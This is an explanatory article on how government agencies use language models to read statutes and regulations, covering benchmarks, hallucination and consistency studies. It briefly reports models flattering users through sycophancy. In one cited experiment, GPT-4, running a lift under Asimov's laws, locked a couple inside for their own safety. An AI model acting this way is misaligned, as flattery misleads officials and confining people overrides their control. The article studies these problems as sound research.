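# Language models interpreting statutes and regulations inside government agencies

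## How agencies apply statutes, and where language models come in

Government agencies carry out statutes, the laws that a legislature passes, mainly by writing regulations and deciding individual cases. Regulations fill in what a statute leaves open, while a case might be a claim for unemployment benefit or an application for a licence. Both tasks require reading legal text correctly. Some agencies have begun to use large language models for part of this reading. These are the programs behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which produce text in reply to written instructions.

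Most of the documented uses are in the United States. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) mentions a 2025 proposal by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use a model to help rescind half of all federal regulations. The Department of Transportation has reportedly planned to write proposed rules with Gemini. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported growing concern that such uses could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

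### From statute to regulation to decision

A US agency gets its power to make law only from Congress, which may direct it to regulate a particular subject or grant it general authority over a field. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), Congress sometimes orders a rule and sets a schedule for it, but more often the agency surveys its field and decides what to regulate.

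A regulation (also called a "rule" in the US) that an agency issues under such power has the force of law. It is binding and enforceable until someone with the authority changes it or sets it aside. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) quotes a 1987 appeals court ruling that a valid rule of this kind binds everyone "to the same extent as a congressional statute".

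Congress has therefore set a procedure for rulemaking in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions. Under the usual procedure, called notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposed rule and names its legal authority for it. The public then typically has 30 to 60 days to comment. The agency answers the significant comments and publishes a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. It has to reason from the record and may not simply count comments as votes. The same procedure applies when an agency repeals a rule.

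The APA exempts some rules from these steps, including those on grants and benefits, and an agency can skip the proposal if it has "good cause", for instance in an emergency. An agency can also issue a direct final rule, which takes effect on a set date without a prior proposal, when it expects no significant objection. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publish an ordinary proposed rule alongside the direct one and treat any significant adverse comments as comments on that proposal, according to the NRC's *direct final rule* page. The Office of the Federal Register describes a general practice in which an agency that receives adverse comments must withdraw the direct final rule before its effective date.

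Adjudication is an agency's decision on one person's case. Like a rule, it has the force of law. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021) explains that an adjudication settles a specific dispute between specific parties, whereas a rule applies to broad classes of unnamed people. Few adjudications look like trials. The State Department decides millions of visa applications a year through short interviews, and at the Department of Veterans Affairs the official who decides a benefits claim must also help develop the facts. The APA guarantees little in these informal proceedings, but it generally entitles people to learn why an agency turned them down.

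### Required, authorised and forbidden

A statute can relate to a regulation in three ways. Suppose Congress had passed a hypothetical Charter Boats Act, under which an agency licenses skippers who carry paying passengers, and the agency had issued a regulation requiring every licensed skipper to complete a first-aid course. Whether that regulation is lawful depends on what the Act says.

| Sentence in the Act | Status of the first-aid rule | What the agency can do |
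|---|---|---|
| "The agency shall require every skipper to complete a first-aid course." | Required | It must keep the rule for as long as the sentence stands |
| "The agency may set licence conditions that protect passengers." | Authorised | It may keep, change or repeal the rule, with the proper procedure and reasons |
| "The agency shall not require any training beyond the navigation examination." | Forbidden | It has no power to impose the rule |

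A rule also counts as forbidden if no statute gives the agency power to make it.

Suppose an official asks whether the Act requires the first-aid rule, and the correct answer is no. The rule is still lawful if the Act lets the agency set conditions that protect passengers, but it is unlawful if the Act bars extra training. The answer is no in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the rule is lawful. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court may strike down a rule because it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory authority, violates a constitutional right or was made without following required procedure. The lack of a statutory requirement for the rule is not one of the listed grounds. Agencies often choose their own subjects under general authority, so a search for rules that no statute requires would presumably turn up many ordinary, lawful ones.

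The finding establishes that the statute leaves the agency free to drop the rule. Doing so is a policy choice, so the agency must give reasons and usually hold a comment period. The label can also affect procedure. The Office of the Federal Register says an agency may have good cause to skip comment when Congress has left it no discretion over the outcome. An agency that mistakes an authorised rule for a forbidden one might wrongly conclude that it can drop the rule without consulting the public.

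It is also harder to check whether an Act authorises something than whether it requires it, because the sentence that grants the power may be in a different part of the Act from anything about first aid. A reader who has only the first-aid provisions will then miss it.

### How a language model produces an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts the text better. In post-training, they reward outputs that people prefer or that pass some check, and penalise others.

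When an official uses the finished model, software joins the official's instructions (the prompt) and any supplied documents into one text. The model computes a probability for each word or fragment of a word that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many recent models generate intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, which improves results on problems that can be broken into parts.

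A language model does not look up the law unless someone has set it up to do so. It can work from the Act's wording if the Act is in the prompt. Otherwise, its output depends on what it learned in training, and Ascher warns that models may then do poorly on specific questions. Some systems search a database and add the passages they find to the prompt, so the answer depends on whether the search found the right clause.

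A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, such as a citation to a section that does not exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to both stages of training. Models learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears once or never in the training text, a model can only produce a plausible date. Their mathematical analysis implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Section numbers and effective dates seem more like birthdays than spelling in this respect.

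Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions. But developers mostly grade models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing pays. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) has a neat example from two of the company's models of that year, on a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
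| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

Scored on right answers alone, the model with almost three times as many errors comes out ahead.

Giving the model the statute should reduce how often it invents sections. It helps less with outputs that contradict the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues treat as a separate kind of hallucination. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in its prompt and has only one D. A comparable legal error is to leave out an exception in a clause the official has just pasted in.

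Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer that its user or prompt seems to want. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) measured how much wording alone changes the answers of 106 models, using 20 everyday choices between two defensible options, such as names for a cat. When the user announced a settled preference and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Ending the sentence with "right?" lowered agreement in many newer models. Compared with a neutral question, GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement rate fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 points when the user had "settled on" the option.

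The wording that raised agreement was tested on cat names rather than statutes, and its effect may be smaller when a legal question has a clear answer. But many questions about statutory authority have two defensible answers, and an official who begins a prompt with the agency's conclusion is using similar wording. Ascher recommends that whoever reviews a model's output should also see the prompt that produced it.

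Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. This is partly by design, since the software usually picks each word with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Setting it to zero should remove the randomness but often does not, possibly because different servers round their arithmetic slightly differently. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models each of 500 hard questions 20 times at temperature zero, using questions from appeals on which the judges had split. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

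*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) repeated a grading task on Thai bar exam essays with newer models, again at temperature zero. Claude 4.6 Opus gave practically the same marks every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro did not. The variation seen in the 2024 models therefore persists in some newer ones, and whether an agency encounters it depends on which model it buys. Ascher suggests asking the same question more than once and treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can repeat the same misreading every time.

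### Three tasks, and one misread clause

The evidence on agencies concerns three tasks. One is comparing rules with statutes, as a tool at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) did for housing regulations. For this task, the model needs all the relevant law, and the question put to it has to distinguish authorised rules from forbidden ones. Another task is applying rules to a person's facts, which Nevada has piloted in unemployment benefit appeals. This adds a second source of error, because the model must extract both the conditions from a rule and the facts from a file.

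The remaining task is drafting the stated reasons for a new rule or a refusal letter. A model's fluency is most useful here, and also most risky. Ascher notes that a model will usually argue for a weak position if instructed to, so a well-written justification is poor evidence that anyone weighed the alternatives. This also matters legally, because a court reviewing the agency's action will examine the reasons it gave.

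The consequences of an error depend on where it enters the agency's process. Suppose the Charter Boats Act requires the agency to refuse a licence to anyone convicted of a boating offence, "unless more than five years have passed since the conviction", and a model leaves out the exception.

If the model is drafting the regulation, the text becomes "the agency will refuse a licence to any applicant with a conviction for a boating offence". If nobody catches this before the rule is final, a skipper with a nine-year-old conviction is ineligible at every licensing office in the country. Even officials who have read the Act correctly have a rule that requires them to refuse. But the mistake is public, so a commenter can point it out, and one successful lawsuit can remove it for everybody.

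If the regulation is right and the model makes the mistake while reading applications, the mistake affects one applicant at a time. The model finds the old conviction and recommends refusal, and an official signs. The agency then runs the same model with the same instructions on the next file, so the next skipper with an old conviction may also be refused. A human official who misreads a clause also repeats the error, but only across that official's own caseload. The pattern is hard to see because each refusal sits in a separate file, and each applicant has to notice the mistake and appeal. If the model also drafts the refusal letter, it may cite the Act without the exception, and the applicant may never learn that there was one. The model's answers can also vary between runs, so two skippers with identical records may unfairly get different results.

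### The kinds of evidence

Controlled tests give models legal questions and score the answers. *Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 experiment of this type that puts models in the role of judge, fixes the legally correct outcome in advance. It explains the advantage over real cases, where the correct outcome is often open to dispute and the published opinion may already be in the model's training data. However, a tidy test question may resemble an agency's work only loosely.

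Agencies mostly rely on a person to check a model's output. Experiments on human reviewers are relevant to this safeguard and to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Documents that agencies have released can show what staff asked a model to do and what it produced, but they usually include no answer key for scoring the output. Reports on pilots cover real cases, but depend heavily on what an agency or its supplier chooses to disclose.

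Public inquiries have examined particular failures in much more depth, with access to officials and internal papers. They studied earlier automated systems that ran on fixed rules, so their findings are better evidence of how agencies handle a machine's legal errors than of how often a language model makes them. Legal analysis and court rulings establish what an agency must be able to show when someone challenges its rule or decision.

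## Controlled tests of how well models read legal text

In a statutory reasoning test, the tester prompts a model with a statute and a short set of facts, then compares the model's answer with the known result of applying the statute to those facts. Because the prompt includes the relevant text, a good score should reflect an ability to apply law rather than remember it.

The usual example of a controlled test is SARA (the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment), which Nils Holzenberger and colleagues published in 2020. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), it uses nine sections of the US federal tax code, edited to be self-contained and unambiguous. In one of its cases, which appears in *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), Alice earned $39,212 in 2017 and her spouse Bob had no income. They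 married in February of that year and file separate returns. The task is to calculate how much tax Alice owes.

1. The statute gives a separate filer a standard deduction of $3,000, which leaves $36,212.
2. Alice gets a personal exemption of $2,000, and another $2,000 because Bob has no income. That leaves $32,212 of taxable income.
3. The rate table for separate returns charges $2,767.50 plus 28% of anything above $18,450. The excess is $13,762, and 28% of that is $3,853.36.
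4. The total is $6,620.86, or $6,621 to the nearest dollar.

(These are the amounts in the text of the code, without the inflation adjustments that apply to a real 2017 return.)

The exemption for Bob is easy to miss because it is in a different section from the rates and depends on a fact about somebody else. A model that missed it would answer $7,181, which is 8.5% too high. Sadowski and Chudziak, like some other testers, count any answer within 10% as correct, so they would accept this one. A model can therefore score well on that measure while missing provisions.

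SARA also has yes/no questions, in which the model decides whether a statement follows from the statute and the facts. Blair-Stanek and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3, an early model, made clear reasoning errors on SARA and especially on synthetic statutes, which researchers invent so that no model can have seen them before. Those results are now only of historical interest. Also in 2023, LegalBench, a joint project of lawyers and computer scientists, included SARA among its 162 tasks, which cover six types of legal reasoning (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*).

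### Newer models on the tax cases

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, gave SARA to a dozen models with all the statutes in the prompt. They counted a tax calculation as correct only if the amount was exactly right. These are some of their results:

| Model | Yes/no questions right | Tax exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 42% |
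| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 90% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 94% | 82% |

GPT-4o scores almost as well as GPT-5.1 on the yes/no questions, but it gets only one tax bill in ten right. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the table has no scores for models an agency would be likely to buy today.

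A model's settings matter at least as much as its version. Sadowski and Chudziak tested six models on 91 SARA cases, using each model's default configuration and requiring a single number as the answer. GPT-5 mini came within 10% of the correct tax on 96.7% of the cases, Qwen3.7-Plus on 93.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 91.6% and Kimi K2.5 on 89.4%. GPT-5.2 did so on only 29.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17.9%. Yet in the other study, GPT-5.2 scored 73% by the stricter measure of exact answers. The likely explanation is that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer without intermediate reasoning steps by default, and they can't write out the arithmetic when the format allows only one number. An agency that connects a model to a form with one numeric field could get much less accurate answers than it expected from the model's benchmark score.

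Another problem is that SARA has been public since 2020, so its cases may be in the models' training data. To test for this, Kordjamshidi and colleagues showed each model a SARA case among several reworded versions of it and asked which was the original. A model that has never seen the dataset should do no better than chance. On a scale where 0% is chance, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90%, GPT-5.2 about 67% to 73%, and GPT-4o about 25% to 29%.

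The researchers then made versions of the dataset that changed the dollar amounts and dates in the statute, the figures in the cases, or both. On yes/no questions that need a calculation, GPT-5 fell from 98% on the original to 85% with only the statute changed and 73% with both changed. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99% to 84% and then to 75%. GPT-4o, which showed less sign of having seen the data, stayed at about 80% throughout.

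This looks like memorisation, although part of the drop may have another cause. In many of the altered questions, the wrong answers are only 1% to 5% away from the right tax, which may make them harder to reject. The exact calculations avoid this problem, and scores fell less on them: GPT-5 went from 80% to 74% with both changes, Gemini 3 Pro from 81% to 73% and GPT-5.1 from 82% to 66%. Rewording the facts without changing any numbers made little difference to most models.

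So the models handled unfamiliar phrasing well and unfamiliar thresholds less well. This is a problem for agencies because legislatures and agencies often amend thresholds, and a model may have learned last year's figure in training when its prompt gives this year's.

One possible remedy is to take the calculation away from the model. Kordjamshidi and colleagues also had the models translate each case into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and then ran the result against a Prolog version of the statute. Gemini 3 Pro scored between 96% and 98% this way on the original and altered versions of the yes/no questions that need a calculation. On the yes/no questions that don't need one, it scored 80%, compared with 92% when it answered directly. People had written the Prolog version of the statute by hand, so the experiment shows that models can turn a story into structured facts, but not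 that they can turn a statute into correct code, where a single misreading would affect everybody.

### Facts that are missing or contradict each other

Sadowski and Chudziak mainly wanted to see how models handle defective facts. They removed a necessary number from some cases and added a contradictory sentence to others. They instructed the models to return no answer if the facts did not determine the tax.

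When a figure such as Alice's income was missing, the models declined to answer in 27% to 92% of cases and almost never gave the original answer. They handled contradictions much worse. In one version of Alice's case, the text states both that the couple file jointly and that they file separately. Joint filing would lower the tax to about $4,382, but GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 without mentioning the contradiction. Across 108 contradictory cases, the four models that were accurate on clean cases declined to answer at most 15% of the time and gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time.

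The same models did far better when the prompt asked them only to check the facts, flagging 75% to 83% of the contradictions. Sadowski and Chudziak combined the two prompts so that the system withholds its answer whenever the check finds a conflict. This lowered accuracy on clean cases by at most about five percentage points.

An agency could add such a check cheaply, but it would reliably catch only some problems. The checking prompt caught 95% to 97% of conflicts about filing status but only 30% to 59% of conflicts about dependants. Some of the conflicts about dependants are not strict contradictions, since a person can have a child who is not legally a dependant. The prompt also reported missing facts in 80% of the clean cases, so it would be little help in deciding whether a file is complete. Because the same model does both jobs, it can miss the same problem in both.

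### Finding every provision of one kind

In the SARA tests, somebody has already chosen the relevant law, but an official who wants to know whether any statute authorises a regulation has to find the statute first. Two measures of how well a search does this are precision, the share of the items found that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct items that are found. Suppose a legal code contains 100 provisions that give an agency power to make rules, and a system lists 90 provisions, of which 81 are correct. Its precision is 90% (81 of 90) and its recall is 81% (81 of 100).

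A wrong item on the list wastes some of a reviewer's time, but a missing item may never be noticed. If the missing item was the sentence that authorised a rule, the rule will look unlawful.

Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) for this kind of search. As Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Is the Law?*, the software first splits a legal code into pieces of about 1,000 words that follow the code's own numbering. It then attaches the headings above each piece, the definitions that apply to its terms, and any lead-in or later proviso that changes its meaning.

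These additions are necessary because many provisions are fragments. One paragraph of the US Code consists of "any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and some further detail. Readers need the lead-in, several lines earlier, to know that this is an item in a plan the President must send to Congress within 120 days. They need another section for the definition of the "Corporation" that the paragraph mentions.

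To run a search, a user describes what counts as relevant and can add examples. A language model expands the description into detailed criteria, and a broad keyword filter reduces the code to several thousand candidates. A model then compares each candidate separately with the criteria and records a decision with reasons. Surani and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, for this.

They tested STARA on three lists that people had already tried to compile:

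| Search | Already known | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that Congress requires | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

To measure recall, the researchers checked how many of the known items STARA had found. They read every apparent miss and removed it from the comparison if the old list was wrong or the provision was no longer in force. To measure precision, they drew 50 of STARA's results at random for each search and judged them by hand.

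Both figures are less certain than they appear. The 94% precision comes from 47 correct results out of 50, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The recall figures depend on older lists that are incomplete. The list of federal crimes, for example, came from a search for set phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned". STARA also uses keywords, so the provisions such a search can find are presumably easier for STARA to find too. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that STARA and the older lists may miss some of the same provisions. A crime defined in unusual wording could be absent from both, and the recall figure would not count it as a miss.

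Still, STARA does far better than general tools. In the search for federal crimes, *What Is the Law?* reports recall of 14.4% for Google's Gemini Deep Research, 7.2% for Westlaw's AI survey tool and 4.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Each figure is the best of three runs with the tool's 2025 version. The two Deep Research products write reports from web searches and don't go through a legal code provision by provision, so the comparison mostly shows that an exhaustive search needs a system built for one. It also suggests that preparing the text can matter more than having the newest model.

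Stanford RegLab's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (2025) describes a partnership with the San Francisco City Attorney's Office that used STARA to search for the city's commissions. In November 2024, voters had approved a task force to streamline the commissions, but nobody had a complete list of them. Estimates ran from 115 to 135. The office had counted 132 in 2022, and a civil grand jury later found more. City officials defined commissions for the search to include boards, councils, task forces and working groups, and to exclude, among others, the Board of Supervisors and its own committees. STARA searched the municipal code and 15,833 city resolutions, nearly 16 million words in total.

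This was a sensible job for a model. The officials settled the definition themselves, they could check the citations in the list it produced, and a wrong entry harmed no one. STARA's task did not include deciding whether a commission should continue. Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the US Code, the Code of Federal Regulations and the codes of all 50 states among the texts STARA now covers, so it could in principle search for the statute behind a regulation, though the tests here did not measure that.

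### When the answer key is wrong

Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months a year compiling a comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. Researchers turned this compilation into a benchmark called LaborBench. A typical question is whether a given state lets unemployed people start a business while they receive benefits. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 of the benchmark's yes/no questions to test STARA and two commercial products.

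| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every question | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, with the answer key corrected | 92% | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw AI mostly answered yes, and was not much more accurate than a system that always did. Lexis+ AI missed most of the relevant laws. Its answers also depended on how many states the user selected: on a sample of 24 questions, 12 answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50. (These are scores for products as they stood when tested, and suppliers can change the models inside them.)

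The corrected 92% in the last row of the table is not comparable with the commercial products' scores. STARA appeared to have given 181 false positives, but when Afane and colleagues read the statutes, they found that 135 of these were correct and that the Labor Department's lawyers had missed them. The official compilation lacked nine provisions for Michigan alone. The researchers did not check all of Westlaw AI's 596 apparent false positives because there were too many. On three sample questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were correct, against 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 7 of 9 for STARA. Some of the researchers also worked on STARA, but the omissions from the compilation are easy to verify from the citations.

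One of STARA's genuine errors involved a Michigan law that allows the state to share information with the US Department of Agriculture for the food stamp programme. STARA treated it as authority to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, which is a different power. Westlaw AI made the same kind of mistake with laws on deducting child support. Both systems found provisions on the right subject but misread what those provisions authorised.

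STARA also reported an expired benefit formula as a current method. Michigan's code still contains the formula, which covers claims that began before October 2000, and the question had not specified whether historical provisions count.

Most of the 69 misses seem to come from how STARA searched for provisions rather than how the model read them. Two questions account for 24 of the misses, including one on whether a state accepts people who look only for part-time work. States word these provisions in many ways, and the keyword filter removed some before they reached the model. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on part-time work is in a regulation or policy document, and STARA had searched only statutes.

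### Asking a model what a word ordinarily means

The tests so far assume that each question has a right answer, even if the answer key is wrong. But many legal disputes are about words that have more than one reasonable reading. US judges often try to resolve these disputes by looking for the ordinary meaning, which is what the words would mean to a typical speaker of the language.

In 2024 a federal appeals court decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a case about whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) recounts that Judge Kevin Newsom wrote a concurring opinion about asking ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT's answer defined the word as altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", with examples such as planting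 trees and installing paths, fences and water features.

Newsom argues that models learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads, so they should be able to predict how people generally use a word, and that they can also take account of context. Judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, and they have no time to survey the public. A judge who uses a model can at least publish the prompt and the answer. In a later case on the phrase "physically restrained", Newsom described models as an aid alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

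The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made a similar case for contracts in 2024. They used GPT, Llama and Claude models to interpret disputed terms. One question was whether "other affiliates" in a music royalty agreement covered companies that became affiliates later. They also numerically measured how close possible meanings were to a term, and found that "heavy rainfall" was closer to "flood" than "burst pipe" was. They argue that a model doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it is harder to misuse than existing methods.

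Newsom himself raised objections. Models can hallucinate, and they learn little from people who seldom write online. They can also miss regional usage. When asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described a sled but not the woolly hat the word means in some places. Lawyers might try different prompts until they get the answer they want.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes from an earlier survey of more than 1,300 Americans. In one dispute, a driver has cover for "car accessories" and the satnav is damaged in an accident. The survey had asked people whether the policy covers the loss, and collected about 30 answers for each dispute. The models were GPT-4, GPT-2 and open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Ministral and Gemma families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

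The researchers phrased the question in nine ways. Some versions changed only the order of the answers, such as "yes or no?" and "no or yes?". Others asked whether the person is *not* covered, whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement, or which of two lettered options is right. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a reliable reader should reach the same conclusion each time.

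All nine phrasings led to the same conclusion in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. GPT-4 was unanimous on 5 of the 138 disputes, and on another 63, eight of the nine phrasings agreed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 changed its rate of "covered" answers by 46 percentage points when the statement put to it was worded negatively. Three models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes/no question, which can hardly reflect the facts of the disputes.

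Some of the phrasings are hard for people too, particularly "do you disagree that John is not covered?", which a judge is unlikely to use. But even without the four most troublesome phrasings, the answers were unanimous in only a third of the cases.

The researchers then compared the models' answers with the survey using R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a straight line based on the model's answers can account for, where 1 is a perfect fit. GPT-4 reached 0.60 with its best phrasing and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.52, while none of the smaller models got above 0.5. With a cut-off fitted to the survey data, GPT-4's answers predicted the majority view in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

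In a few cases, GPT-4's judgment differed widely from people's. In one dispute, an artist fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the house. The insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured cover.

These results are a serious problem for using those particular models to determine ordinary meaning, but they are weaker evidence about current models. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages to test Newsom's claim that training on a vast amount of text is enough. They also looked at the first word of the answer, so the models could not reason before answering. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on today's reasoning models to know how much of the instability remains. Parikh's tests on everyday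 choices, described earlier, suggest that wording still has some effect in 2026.

Purushothama and colleagues also raise a more basic objection, which better scores would not remove. They argue that when a model explains a word, it probably draws on what people have written about the word, such as dictionary entries and forum discussions, rather than on how people use it. If so, the model is closer to a summary of dictionaries than to a survey of speakers. It might be a good summary, but it would not be the new kind of evidence Newsom hoped for.

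### Inconsistent readings, and readings that settle too much

Ambiguity can also lead models to interpret the same rule differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in the written principles that AI companies use to train chatbots. A principle such as "minimise harm" might cover only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm as well. In one example, the researchers had GPT-4 operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics during a virus lockdown, and it locked a couple inside for their own safety.

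He and colleagues tested two remedies from the legal system on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. One was to rewrite the ambiguous rule, much as an agency clarifies a statute by regulation. The other was to tell a panel of interpreters which method of interpretation to use, as courts do with canons of construction. Both made the interpreters agree significantly more often about whether a response complied with the rule.

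An agency can't rewrite a statute, but it can clarify its own regulations before a model applies them, and it can specify the method of interpretation in the prompt. This would probably make decisions more uniform, but they could still be unlawful, since the prescribed method might lead every model to the same wrong reading.

Uniformity can itself be a problem when a term has several legitimate meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of those meanings, bypassing the process by which people would normally argue about the term. The paper mentions an Iowa school district that had to comply with a state law against library books depicting "sex acts". In 2023 the district used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

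People and institutions also settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models differ because they apply the same tendency to a huge number of questions, users often treat a polished answer as final, and nobody identifiable has to justify the choice or hear an appeal. They accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful, and that this is harmful only in some cases. Their paper is a conceptual argument with examples, so it doesn't show how often the harm occurs.

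The argument is stronger for agencies than for casual users, because legislatures sometimes leave a term open on purpose. He and his colleagues note that vague wording helps legislators reach agreement and leaves room for new circumstances. For example, the hypothetical Charter Boats Act allows "licence conditions that protect passengers". This might cover only physical safety, or it might also let the agency require skippers to insure passengers' deposits. If an official asks a model about the clause and gets a confident paragraph about physical safety, the agency may never consider the other reading. The official could easily guard against this by asking the model for the best case for each reading.

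### Models in the role of judge

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, studied a task closer to adjudication, where a decision-maker has a long file and must weigh law against other considerations. They repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The original experimenters had varied whether the available precedent supported upholding or reversing the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. The precedent was legally relevant, but the defendant's character was not supposed to be.

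Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant. Its decisions followed the precedent to a significant degree and did not depend on the defendant's character. The judges had done roughly the opposite. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while about 40% of the judges did. Law students in an earlier version of the experiment had upheld it about 91% of the time.

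The researchers then tested other models, including o4-mini, GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout and versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 12 of 14 runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro consistently followed precedent and ignored sympathy. GPT-4.1 was the exception, and its results show how fragile such findings can be. It followed the precedent at one temperature setting but tended to decide against it at another.

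Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that most of these models were better judges than the human judges, because the same reasoning would make law students better judges too. Part of an experienced judge's job may be to depart from a rule to avoid a bad outcome. Posner and Saran suggest that models might decide low-stakes disputes where people agree that the rules should apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results.

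The study is limited because it used one unusual case and a small group of judges, and GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents. The distinction it draws is still useful for agencies. Ignoring sympathy is a virtue when deciding whether a claimant earned enough to qualify for benefits, but other provisions call for judgement about the person. For instance, some states can waive repayment of unemployment benefits on grounds of "equity or good conscience", and a mechanical reading of that phrase would miss its purpose.

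### What these tests leave out

Officials often work from manuals, policy memos and guidance that interpret the statute and sometimes fill its gaps. SARA has none of these, and LaborBench includes them in only parts of its answer key. A model could apply the statute correctly and still contradict the agency's published policy, or follow an old manual that conflicts with the statute. A test that supplies a single clean text would not detect either error.

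The facts in the tests are also much tidier than those in a real file. Alice's case takes a few sentences, while a benefits file may contain scanned forms, an employer's letter that conflicts with the claimant's account, and notes from three officials. The contradictions added in Sadowski and Chudziak's study bring its cases closer to real files, but each is a single plain sentence, and models still calculated an answer despite most of them.

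When a question has no agreed answer, testers can measure only whether a model is consistent or matches a survey. But an agency has to choose a reading and defend it, and US courts now look for the best reading without deferring to the agency. A survey of ordinary speakers may help little with a technical term in a banking or drug statute.

None of the tests described here measures whether a model can tell if a statute requires, authorises or forbids a given regulation, the three-way question from the previous section. LaborBench comes closest because it includes questions about what state agencies have power to do, and the errors on it included confusing one power with another. A proper test would need real regulations, the full body of law behind each one, and labels from several lawyers working independently. The lawyers would sometimes disagree, and a good test would record those disagreements.

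## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

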